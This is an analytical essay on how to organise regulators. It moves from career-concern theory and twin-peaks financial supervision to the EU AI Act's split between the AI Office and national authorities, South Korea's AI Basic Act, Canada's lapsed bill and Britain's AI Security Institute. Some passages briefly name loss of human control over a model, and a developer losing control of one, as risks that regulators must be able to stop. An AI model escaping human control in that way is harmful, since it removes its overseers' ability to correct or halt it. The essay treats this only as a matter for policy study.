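Reputation usually motivates regulators more than bonuses do. Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole analysed that case in *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999). In such models, officials work hard because good results persuade others that they are talented, which brings promotion or a better job elsewhere.

Dewatripont and colleagues found that giving an agency several missions weakens its officials' reputational incentive to do their jobs well. The effect is worse when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is pursuing. If a bank fails under a regulator with two duties, outsiders can't easily tell whether its supervisors were incompetent or were busy with a mis-selling case. The failure then does less harm to the supervisors' reputations, so they have less reason to prevent it. The same model implies that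 specialised officials have stronger incentives, and that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy.

An earlier paper, *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1994), describes public agencies as having many goals, no clear weights for them and no way to measure some of them. It concludes that rational officials could settle on any of several missions. For instance, the staff of an integrated regulator with two legal duties may come to treat one of them as the real job. The FSA, whose objectives never mentioned the soundness of banks, fits this description reasonably well.

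ASIC's preference for negotiation is harder to explain this way, because ASIC already had a separate mandate. Career incentives may be part of the reason. Tirole lists private-sector jobs among the things officials work for, and an official who hopes to join a bank wants the bank to think well of her, however clear her agency's mission is.

### The case for a single agency

The argument against separation is that a single agency can share its information and overheads. *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (Čihák and Podpiera, 2006) lists the usual claims for an integrated supervisor: it can run one data system, offer specialists a better career and avoid disputes over jurisdiction, and it has no other supervisor to blame when something goes wrong.

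Most of these claims are about merging the supervisors of banks, insurers and securities firms, and a twin-peaks country does much of that too, since its prudential agency can examine a conglomerate's bank and insurer together. The arguments specifically against twin peaks are narrower. Two agencies need two sets of offices, lawyers and computers, and may ask the same bank for the same records. If these overheads came to 5 for each agency, the bill in the first example would rise from 23 to 36.

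Jurisdictional gaps are harder to address through incentives, because neither agency is rewarded for work that each believes is the other's. The delay in checking what DSB told savers about its subordinated deposits was a small example. A merged agency might also have neglected the wording, but it could not have assumed that another agency was responsible. A column on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, links the structure of supervision to gaps between supervisors and poor exchange of information, but does not count it among the root causes of the 2008 crisis.

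Any reorganisation is also disruptive. According to Čihák and Podpiera, a 2002 review of APRA found that the merger which created it had driven away experienced people, and that their replacements took time to learn the industry. Supervision suffered in the short term, which may help explain why APRA, in its third year, was slow to respond to HIH. A country that splits an integrated regulator runs a similar risk, however good the new design is.

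### What the cross-country studies found

Theory can't show whether the benefits of separation outweigh these drawbacks, so several groups of economists have compared countries. The early studies used grades for how far each country complied with international standards for supervising banks, insurers and securities markets. Most of the grades came from assessors in a joint programme of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

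Čihák and Podpiera first compared bank supervision in 65 countries, using assessments mostly from 2000 to 2002. They added each country's grades into a score between 30 and 120. The 12 countries with integrated supervisors scored about 14 points higher on average. The difference fell to 8 points when they allowed for the general quality of each country's regulation. When they allowed for income per head instead, it fell below 5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Rich countries tended to have both good supervision and integrated supervisors.

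In a smaller sample of 36 countries, they compared four aspects of supervision in each of the three industries, again allowing for income. Integrated supervisors did better on some aspects of insurance and securities supervision, by about 0.4 on a four-point scale. Four of the 12 comparisons passed a lenient statistical test, and only one passed the usual test. Countries with integrated supervisors also had more even quality of supervision across the three industries.

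The expected savings did not show up in staffing. From 1996 to 2003, supervisory staff grew by 16 per cent on average in 14 countries that integrated their supervisors between 1998 and 2002, compared with 23 per cent in the full sample of 61. Staffing changes varied so much between countries that the difference could easily be due to chance. The count also left out support staff, where some of the savings might have been.

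Čihák and Podpiera's study counted a country as integrated if one agency supervised the soundness of banks, insurers and securities firms, even if another agency handled conduct. So Australia and the Netherlands counted as integrated, alongside Singapore. The results are about merging supervision across industries, and they neither support nor undermine separating soundness from conduct.

In a later study, *Integrated financial supervision*, Čihák and Podpiera (2008) did distinguish between forms of integration. Using compliance data from 84 countries, they again found better insurance and securities supervision where integration was greater. Among the integrated designs, they found "some support" for twin peaks. This is the most direct statistical evidence for twin peaks, but it can rest on only a handful of cases because so few countries had adopted the design by then.

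After the crisis, economists could study results instead of compliance. Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn (2013), in *The economic crisis*, studied how well the economies of 102 countries held up in 2008 and 2009. They measured how consolidated each country's supervision was with an index normally used for market concentration. In its standard form, the index squares each agency's share of the work and adds the results, so a single agency scores 1 and two equal agencies score 0.5. Countries with more consolidated supervision did worse. The central bank's involvement made no significant difference.

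This appears to contradict the earlier studies and favour having several regulators, but it offers little support for twin peaks in particular, because a country with five specialised agencies would score lower on the index than one with two. The same study also found that countries with better governance of their supervisors did worse. Bocconi University's summary of an earlier version adds that better public governance in general and greater financial liberalisation were also associated with worse results.

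A plausible explanation is that the crisis hit rich, well-governed countries hardest because their large banks were heavily exposed to international markets, not because they were well governed. These countries had also tended to consolidate their supervisors, so consolidation would look harmful even if it made no difference. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but only for differences between countries that researchers have thought of and can measure.

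That earlier version, *The Economic Crisis* (Masciandaro, Pansini and Quintyn, 2011), also explored whether separate institutions for macroprudential policy and for the supervision of individual firms could check each other. That division would not settle who protects customers.

*Who Should Supervise?* (2011), by Barry Eichengreen and Nergiz Dincer, bears on a different question, which is where to put the prudential agency. Twin-peaks countries differ on this. Eichengreen and Dincer found that countries with independent supervisors outside the central bank had fewer bad loans relative to the size of the economy, after allowing for inflation and income. Savers there also earned higher interest. The evidence that these countries had fewer banking crises was more tentative.

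Two other large comparisons concern how countries choose a structure. Melecký and Podpiera (2013), in *Institutional structures of financial sector supervision, their drivers and historical benchmarks*, followed 98 high- and middle-income countries over about a decade. They found that small, open, more developed economies with better public governance were more likely to integrate supervision, especially prudential supervision. The survey by Calvo and colleagues recorded which models countries had chosen, but did not test which performed better. A 2025 paper by Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, cited by the World Bank, also addresses a different question, namely whether the independence of regulators and supervisors affects financial stability.

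### Why the studies can't settle the question

So few countries use twin peaks that a cross-country study can't average out luck, and a single country's banks can change the result. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) argues that the Netherlands shared nearly all the characteristics that explained Australia's success in 2008, except that Dutch banks were heavily exposed abroad. On this view, this difference was luck and had nothing to do with twin peaks.

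Governments also tend to reorganise their regulators after something goes wrong. A World Bank post on Melecký and Podpiera's results reports that past financial crises made countries much more likely to integrate both prudential and conduct supervision. It suggests that governments expect integrated supervisors to handle crises better.

This can make a regulatory structure look worse or better than it is. If crisis-prone countries choose integration, a study that compares countries at one moment may wrongly attribute their earlier weaknesses to integration. A study that follows one country over time may wrongly attribute a recovery to a change of structure. Britain split the FSA in 2013, when its banks were already recovering from the worst crisis in generations, and they would probably have looked safer a few years later under any regulator.

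For a whole national design, researchers have no equivalent of the $10 billion threshold that Fuster and colleagues used to test the CFPB's effects.

Even a perfect comparison of the usual outcomes would miss much of what twin peaks is for, because bad loans, bank failures and lost output measure only soundness or its consequences. Grades for compliance with the 25 principles for bank supervision also cover little consumer protection. In their 2006 study, Čihák and Podpiera put only two of the principles in the category that included it, and that category also covered financial crime and disclosure. A country could score well overall while its banks were selling useless insurance to millions of people.

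Consumer harm is hard to compare between countries because much of it is found only when someone investigates. The World Bank post reports less conduct supervision in countries with more concentrated and profitable banks, which it treats as a sign of lobbying power. Customers in those countries may need the most protection, yet there may be the fewest official records of their mistreatment. A stricter regulator produces more complaints, cases and compensation. Australia's largest institutions paid much of their compensation for misconduct from years earlier, so a researcher who measured harm by compensation would conclude that customers fared worst just as the regulator began to help them.

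## The European Union: an AI Office for the largest models, national authorities for uses

The European Union has one law for both catastrophic and everyday AI harms, the 2024 AI Act, but divides its enforcement. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models, while authorities in the 27 member states oversee most uses of AI. Despite its resemblance to twin peaks, this division is between models and finished products rather than between regulatory goals, so both the AI Office and the national authorities deal with some catastrophic and some everyday harms.

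### Models and their uses

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The Act requires developers of such models to document how the models work, give firms that build on them the information they need, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. For models with "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires developers to run tests that include deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

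The legal definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must come from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model is widely used or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread on a large scale through the products that firms build on the model.

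All that is hard to measure before a model's release, so Article 51 presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25.

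About 25 models had passed the threshold by 2025, according to *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025). The developer of such a model must notify the Commission but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

National authorities supervise AI systems, meaning the finished products that people use. They enforce the Act's bans, such as the one on software that infers employees' emotions from their faces or voices. They also enforce its rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, border control and safety components in products such as medical devices.

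### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a developer with its European base in Dublin sells access to a model above the threshold. A software firm in Munich uses the model to build a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain in Madrid buys the chatbot. It marks down applicants with foreign surnames. The high-risk rules for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, but the Act already specifies who will enforce them.

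The software firm must report the discrimination to the Spanish authority, because the incident happened in Spain. The firm has 15 days from learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. The Spanish authority must then notify the Commission and inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body. If the fault lies in the underlying model and also counts as a serious incident at the model level, the Dublin developer must report it separately to the AI Office.

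The Spanish authority can demand the chatbot's documentation and the data the software firm used to train and test it. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has exhausted other checks. These materials may not explain how the Dublin developer's model works internally. If the authority can't finish its investigation without that explanation, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant.

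The authority can also order the chatbot off the Spanish market. If the problem extends beyond Spain, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states. Those states must then take similar action unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months. Only the Commission can order the model itself withdrawn, which would also disable many products unrelated to hiring.

### When the developer makes the chatbot too

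The answers change if the Dublin developer builds the hiring chatbot itself. The 2024 Act gave the AI Office power to supervise an AI system when the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, made that power exclusive and extended it to cases where the two developers belong to the same corporate group. It also gave the AI Office exclusive power over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws.

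| Question | Another firm builds the chatbot | The model's developer builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the model? | AI Office | AI Office |
| Who supervises the chatbot's maker? | National authority | AI Office |
| Who supervises the supermarket? | National authority | National authority |
| Who first receives a report of discrimination? | Authority where it happened | AI Office |
| Who can demand the chatbot's documents from its maker? | National authority | AI Office |
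| Who can order the chatbot's withdrawal? | National authority | AI Office, after notifying the national authority |

The supermarket's managers might also ask a general chatbot to rank applications instead of buying a hiring tool. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general product to a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of the product's maker. The supermarket would then probably answer to the Spanish authority for duties it may struggle to meet, since it knows little about how the chatbot works.

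The European Commission's *Article 75* lists exceptions to the AI Office's exclusive power. National authorities still oversee AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure, most systems that police, border agencies and banks provide, and systems used in courts. According to a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, all the EU institutions wanted central oversight where one company provides both model and system, but the Council, which represents national governments, added the exceptions. Hiring isn't one of them, so the AI Office oversees a developer's own hiring chatbot, while national authorities oversee its software for controlling a power grid, even though a fault in that software could cut off power to millions of people.

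For the companies with the most capable models, the AI Office is therefore becoming something close to an integrated regulator. One advantage is that the officials who receive complaints about a company's chatbot can compare them with tests of the underlying model. But this also creates the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because officials may earn more credit for preventing a cyberattack than for correcting a biased ranking. The Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

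The AI Office's new powers over these products allow its staff to enter business premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms during an inspection. A national judge may have to authorise the inspection but cannot review whether it is necessary. If a company disobeys, the office can also fine it up to 5 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

The AI Office can also settle a case by making a company's commitments binding, if they would bring it into line with the law. The Office could easily develop ASIC's habit of negotiating, since it deals with only a handful of large developers. But it must publish the main content of each settlement, so outsiders will at least see what it accepted.

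### Passing on a suspicion

If the Spanish authority suspects the Dublin developer's own chatbot of breaking the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office must take the request seriously and, within four months, either decide to act or explain why it won't. But the request must show "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. That is a higher standard than Hayne proposed for Australia's regulators, and a Spanish official with a few odd complaints might not meet it. Another article of the Omnibus requires only "reason to suspect", so the amount of evidence an authority needs is open to dispute.

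When the AI Office receives an incident report about the Dublin developer's chatbot, it must pass the information to the authority in Ireland, where the developer is based, even though the applicant and the supermarket are in Spain. If the incident infringes fundamental rights, the AI Office must also inform the bodies that protect those rights, but the law doesn't specify in which countries. A Spanish authority still responsible for the supermarket could learn of the discrimination late, or only by asking.

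Article 77 gives equality bodies and similar authorities access to documents that companies keep under the Act. Under the Omnibus, their requests now go through the authority that supervises the product, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. This spares companies duplicate demands, but an equality body's investigation now depends on how quickly another agency acts. The equality body can still question the company directly using any powers it has under other laws.

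Information sharing is limited even within the Commission, which enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Omnibus's preamble allows officials to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This restriction protects companies from officials who use one investigation to search for unrelated offences. It also means that giving two tasks to one institution doesn't guarantee that it can use evidence from one task in the other.

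The member states coordinate through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where each has one representative and the AI Office attends without a vote. Like Australia's Council of Financial Regulators, the board can advise its members but can't give them orders. The Act also has no general tie-break rule like Britain's. If the AI Office and a privacy authority disagreed about whether a developer should keep users' conversations, data protection law would still apply in full, and the courts might have to decide.

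### Which harms are systemic

The Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover discrimination. Palumbo (2026) argues in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that including harm to "society as a whole" makes the category open-ended in practice. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers more detail. Independent experts drafted it with companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or by another method. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

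That chapter names four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Fundamental rights are not on that list. Carey criticised the Code's third draft for placing them among "other types of risk for potential consideration". The final Code requires signatories to consider whether their models pose systemic risks to fundamental rights, including through discrimination, but a developer can conclude that its models pose no such risks. Palumbo also notes that the Act lets companies decide, subject to the Commission's supervision, which of the risks they identify need mitigation.

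The omission matters for the hiring chatbot. Suppose hundreds of firms build hiring tools on one model, and every tool inherits the model's bias against foreign surnames. If one employer wrongly rejected an applicant, the next probably would too. Each national authority would examine the tools on its own market and might see each one as a small problem. Governments adopted macroprudential policy to correct a similar weakness in finance. The AI Office is best placed to see a bias common to many products, but the Code doesn't make developers look for that bias as rigorously as they look for weapons risks.

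Carey mainly objects that "systemic risk" is too vague to guide anyone. High-impact capabilities depend on what the best models can already do, so the standard changes whenever a better one appears. The computing threshold doesn't identify any particular danger, and a smaller model in critical infrastructure could be riskier than a larger one that writes advertisements. Developers therefore help decide what the law requires of them. This criticism of the definition is fair, but a threshold can still help choose which models to examine first. The greater danger is that companies know more than the AI Office about what their models can do, as banks often know more than their supervisors.

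He also identifies a gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems. A product built on a systemic-risk model may face only transparency rules, such as a duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, unless its use is on the high-risk list. An AI agent that negotiates with a company's suppliers could be an example. If an independent firm builds the agent, the AI Office supervises the model, but the national authority may have few rules to enforce against the product.

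On Palumbo's reading of Article 55, this gap is smaller than Carey suggests, because the model's developer must also assess systemic risks that arise from the model's use. The AI Office could ask why the developer had not foreseen that customers would build such agents. But a developer can't foresee everything that thousands of customers will do, and when something goes wrong, the customer may be the first to find out. Carey concedes that giving those customers more duties could overwhelm small firms.

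### Supervisors still to come

The Omnibus also delayed the rules for high-risk uses, which address everyday harms. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due to apply in August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before its deadline gets a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A hiring chatbot launched in November 2027 would be exempt from the high-risk rules until its maker significantly changed the design.

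The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. In the meantime, employers must still obey discrimination and data protection law, but the applicant in Madrid loses the protections meant to ensure a biased tool was caught before she encountered it. Any shortage of national supervisors is also harder to notice while they have fewer rules to enforce.

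Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. By April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those appointments still awaited final approval. The other countries may have appointed authorities that were not yet listed, but an applicant with a complaint there would have been unsure where to send it. The eight included a cybersecurity agency in Italy, a consumer protection agency in Latvia, a telecommunications regulator in Lithuania and a specialised AI agency in Spain. These bodies have different skills and habits, so neighbouring countries may supervise the same hiring tool quite differently.

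The Act requires each country to give its authorities enough money and permanent staff with expertise in AI, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights and safety. That is hard for a small state, which must compete for some of those people with the companies it will supervise. Countries can call on experts from the EU's scientific panel but may have to pay for them.

In September 2025 Ireland named 15 authorities to share the work, including its central bank and its data protection, media, health and workplace regulators. An employment complaint can therefore go to officials who understand employment, but someone has to direct it there and notice when several regulators are seeing the same fault. The Commission listed Ireland's enterprise minister as the country's contact point, and the government planned a new central office to take over coordination. The Act requires national authorities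 to act independently, which is hard to reconcile with using a minister whose job is to attract investment. The AI Office has a similar problem because it is part of a Commission that also promotes Europe's AI industry. Ireland's choices matter well beyond its borders because several of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

The AI Office has not had its enforcement powers long enough to build much of a record. The Commission's best-known intervention over a chatbot so far was under the Digital Services Act. In January 2026, after people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of women and children, the Commission ordered the social network X to preserve documents about Grok and opened an investigation. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems made to create such images, or sold without reasonable safeguards against them.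 Because Grok is built into X, the AI Office will enforce that ban against the company, so an office known mainly for supervising the most dangerous models will also have to deal with a very personal harm.

The AI Act gives oversight of high-risk AI in financial services to the authorities that already supervise banks. A bank's credit-scoring system would go to its financial supervisor, but its hiring chatbot generally would not, because hiring is not a financial service. Banks complain about overlapping supervisors. A large bank may have to answer questions about a single AI system from its financial supervisor, the privacy authority and the European Central Bank, to which national authorities are supposed to pass relevant findings. The European Banking Authority found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and banking law in late 2025, but supervisors applying consistent rules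 can still ask the same questions. In the Netherlands, the financial supervisor could be either DNB or the AFM, and a credit-scoring system that wrongly turns borrowers away concerns both.

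## South Korea's single ministry and Britain's many AI regulators

South Korea's AI law is similar in scope to the EU's, but a single ministry enforces most of it. Britain has no general AI law. It leaves everyday harms to the regulators that already oversee finance, broadcasting, privacy and other fields. A government institute tests the most capable models but can't give their developers orders.

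### One ministry, two sets of duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces both the Act's safety duties for very large models and its duties for "high-impact" uses.

South Korea's safety duties apply only to systems that meet a computing threshold, use cutting-edge technology, and pose risks that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The company must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for incidents, and send the results to the science minister. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens passes the European threshold but not the Korean one, which it would reach with about 1.1 trillion parameters and the same training data.

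The high-impact duties depend on what a system does. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Act, lists ten areas, including nuclear facilities and drinking water as well as hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. One category covers both possible disasters and everyday harms. A company with a high-impact system must plan for its risks, explain its results, protect users, name a human supervisor and keep records for five years. If the company isn't sure whether its system counts, it can ask the ministry, which normally has 30 days to answer and can extend that once, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

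If the Munich software firm sold its hiring chatbot to an employer in Seoul, the firm would answer to the science ministry, and so would the developer of the underlying model if the model was large enough. Officials who found that the chatbot was biased against certain surnames could look for the cause in the model without asking another agency for help.

The ministry shares some of the work. Under the draft decree, a company meets its duties under the AI Basic Act if it takes similar measures under another law, such as the one on digital medical products. This spares companies from duplicating work, but the ministry then relies on other agencies' checks.

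### Small fines and a year's grace

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $22,500 (Min, 2025, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*). The ministry can impose it on a company that doesn't tell users they are dealing with AI, doesn't appoint a Korean representative when it needs one, or disobeys an order to correct or suspend a service. If a company neglects its safety duties, the ministry must first order it to comply and can fine it only if it disobeys. Foreign companies with annual revenue of 1 trillion won must appoint a representative, and a company of that size earns 30 million won in about a quarter of an hour. The ministry's one serious sanction is suspending a popular service, which would cost such a company far more than the fine.

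The ministry has put off fines and most investigations for at least the first year to give companies time to prepare. It makes exceptions only for deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site. That may be a reasonable way to introduce rules on labelling AI-generated pictures, but it makes little sense for the most capable models, because the safety duties exist to prevent deaths.

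### What has crowded out what

By November 2026 the Act had been in force for ten months but had hardly been enforced, so there is too little evidence to tell whether the ministry neglects catastrophic harms in favour of everyday ones, or the reverse. The ministry also had few companies to supervise. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that in January the government took "high-impact" to cover only fully automated systems and said that no domestic service yet qualified. Very few models were large enough for the safety duties to apply.

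Members of the National Assembly have criticised the Act on both counts. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes nine bills, proposed between 22 June and 3 August, to amend it. One, from the conservative member Kim Sung-won, would let the government designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. Another, from Jeon Jong-deok of the left-wing Progressive Party, would extend the high-impact rules to AI that assigns workers jobs and tasks.

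There is better evidence that promoting the industry has crowded out regulation as a whole. The Act also makes the science ministry responsible for supporting AI research, start-ups, training data and data centres. When the ministry published its draft decree, it said it had concentrated on promoting the industry rather than regulating it. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the decree a cornerstone of Korea's effort to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

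Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth, gov’t barely dips toe* reports that only two of the 533 AI projects across the whole government in 2026 directly addressed potential harms. Together they received about 1.4 billion won out of 9.9 trillion, and the media regulator runs both. A science ministry official said one project on AI's adverse effects was proposed for the 2027 budget, or more if work on making AI safe and reliable counted. Writing and enforcing rules costs much less than building data centres, so the small share doesn't prove neglect, but it is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict for officials whose minister wants to be known for growth. Separate agencies for catastrophic and everyday harms would have the same problem if both belonged to ministries with that goal.

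Having a single ministry hasn't closed every jurisdictional gap either. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave an example (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The Act applies to businesses that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own system to screen loan applicants could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. It might then not tell applicants about the AI, so they wouldn't know they had anything to challenge. Kang wanted the government to rule out this reading of the law.

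### The privacy regulator

Korea's privacy law would still give applicants some protection. A separate agency, the Personal Information Protection Commission, enforces it. In August 2025 the commission fined the mobile operator SK Telecom about 135 billion won over a data leak, some 4,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. Privacy law also lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, or ask for an explanation. Min, a privacy counsel, expects most of Korea's meaningful AI oversight to come from this law.

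The commission's role will grow in March 2027, when a new exemption will let developers use personal data to build AI with the commission's approval. Its draft rules, described in Segye Ilbo's *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*, would require developers to put someone in charge of the data and to destroy it when they no longer need it. Korea therefore has a second AI regulator in practice, and a stronger one. But the commission's powers concern personal data, so it could do little about a model that helps someone design a pathogen.

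### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada considered a similar arrangement. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill the government introduced in June 2022, would have let the industry minister regulate high-impact AI and appoint an AI and Data Commissioner from within the department to help enforce the law. The minister later proposed adding duties for general-purpose models, which would have put catastrophic and everyday harms under the same official. Critics objected that the commissioner would not be independent of a department that also promoted the industry. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

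Taylor Owen, a McGill University professor who studies technology and democracy, told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that he was not sure Canada or many other countries were still heading towards a single AI regulator, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He expected governments to make different bodies responsible for different kinds of AI. For the products people use every day, he preferred the approach Canada had already worked out for social media, which requires companies to assess and disclose their risks. He thought any emergency powers would address very different risks and needed to be handled separately.

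Owen is right that catastrophic and everyday harms need different legal tools. Published risk assessments suit a chatbot with millions of users, because its harms build up gradually and outsiders can study them. They would help much less if a developer were losing control of a model, because someone would need the power to stop it within hours. But one agency can hold both tools, as South Korea's science ministry does with its impact assessments and suspension orders. Owen's argument therefore supports separate rules more clearly than separate regulators.

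### The AI Security Institute

In Britain, the AI Security Institute does much of the government's work on catastrophic AI harm. It is part of the science and technology department and tests frontier models, sometimes before release, for dangers such as helping people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, and it can't require them to do so, delay a release or fine anyone.

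The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Parliament didn't have to vote on the change because the institute has no statute of its own.

This is a clearer case of neglecting one goal than anything yet in Korea, although ministers made the choice deliberately and openly. The decision is defensible, because Britain already had an equality regulator to deal with discrimination, while hardly anyone else in government could test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The institute still studies some effects on ordinary users, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the everyday half of its remit lasted only fifteen months.

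### Regulators with other jobs

For most other AI harms, Britain relies on existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper gave them five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to challenge a decision. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the government promised to pass a law, when parliamentary time allowed, requiring the regulators to take these principles into account.

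If a supermarket in Manchester used the hiring chatbot, a rejected applicant could take the supermarket to an employment tribunal for discrimination. The equality regulator could investigate the supermarket, and the data protection regulator could ask how the chatbot had used the applicant's personal data. Both regulators can already act, while the EU's rules for hiring tools are still to come. But no British regulator is responsible for the model as a whole, so it's unclear who would notice if a hundred other employers' tools had inherited the same bias from it.

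The case for this arrangement is that these regulators already know the businesses they oversee. The government's example was AI in critical infrastructure, where some uses, such as checking machinery for superficial scratches, carry little risk. An official who knows the industry can tell these uses from the dangerous ones, while a central AI regulator might treat them all as high risk.

Finance offers a stronger example, because the FCA already has suitable powers. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to try to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and its Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business. Both apply whether a person or a computer makes the decision. A British bank that screens loan applicants with its own AI can't escape the FCA by claiming that it provides loans and not AI. (Korean banks have financial regulators too,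 so the gap Kang identified is in the AI Basic Act and not in all of Korean law.)

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, founded in 2020, is meant to coordinate this work. Its members are the FCA and the regulators for competition, communications and data protection. They do joint research, and from 2024 they ran a pilot in which a firm could ask one question about several regulators' rules and get a single answer. The forum can't give its members orders. Neither the AI Security Institute nor the equality regulator is a member. Their staff can still talk to the members, but the forum gives the institute's staff, who test for catastrophic harms, no regular way to meet the regulators who hear about everyday harms.

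The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and data, called the British approach "all eyes, no hands". It said the government had become good at looking out for risks but lacked the powers or money to prevent them or respond effectively afterwards. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a bill to create an AI Authority that would coordinate the regulators and accredit independent auditors. Companies would have to let those auditors inspect them. The bill has not become law. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not yet introduced a bill.

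The objection is too sweeping, because the FCA can impose unlimited fines. It is much more persuasive for frontier models, where the institute that knows most about the danger can only advise.

### Frontier models and the banks

On 15 May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier models and cyberattacks. They told financial firms that the models represented a "step-change in capability", according to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog. They said boards should understand the threat and replace systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should also fix more security flaws and fix them faster, check the open-source software they depend on, and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

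The statement shows that British regulators can coordinate on a catastrophic risk without a new AI agency. But it wasn't a hard test, because prudential and conduct regulators both want banks to survive an attack, so they had no conflict that required Britain's tie-break rule. The three also work together constantly on other matters.

All the advice was about what financial firms should do. The three bodies can make a bank fix flaws in its software, but they can't make an AI developer delay a model that is unusually good at finding them. The AI Security Institute can test the model but can't stop its release either. So Britain depends on the likely victims to defend themselves, which is more realistic for a large bank than for a hospital or a small charity.

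### Financial advice from a chatbot

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) predicts that consumers will increasingly let AI systems make financial decisions for them and carry out transactions within agreed limits. Sheldon Mills, an executive director, led the review for the FCA's board and published it on 6 July.

Suppose a woman asks her bank's chatbot whether to pay off her mortgage or buy a particular investment fund, and it recommends the fund. If that advice was unsuitable, she can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman, an independent body that can order compensation. She might get the same answer from a general chatbot whose developer has no FCA licence. It is less clear whether the developer has given financial advice in the legal sense, and the ombudsman generally can't help with complaints about unlicensed firms.

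The boundary between what needs a licence and what doesn't had already caused trouble at London Capital and Finance, a licensed firm that sold unregulated bonds. The first of Mills's seven recommendations was to secure and adapt this boundary. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA will review it within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027. Mills also recommended a public-interest AI service to help people with their finances, as an alternative to commercial chatbots.

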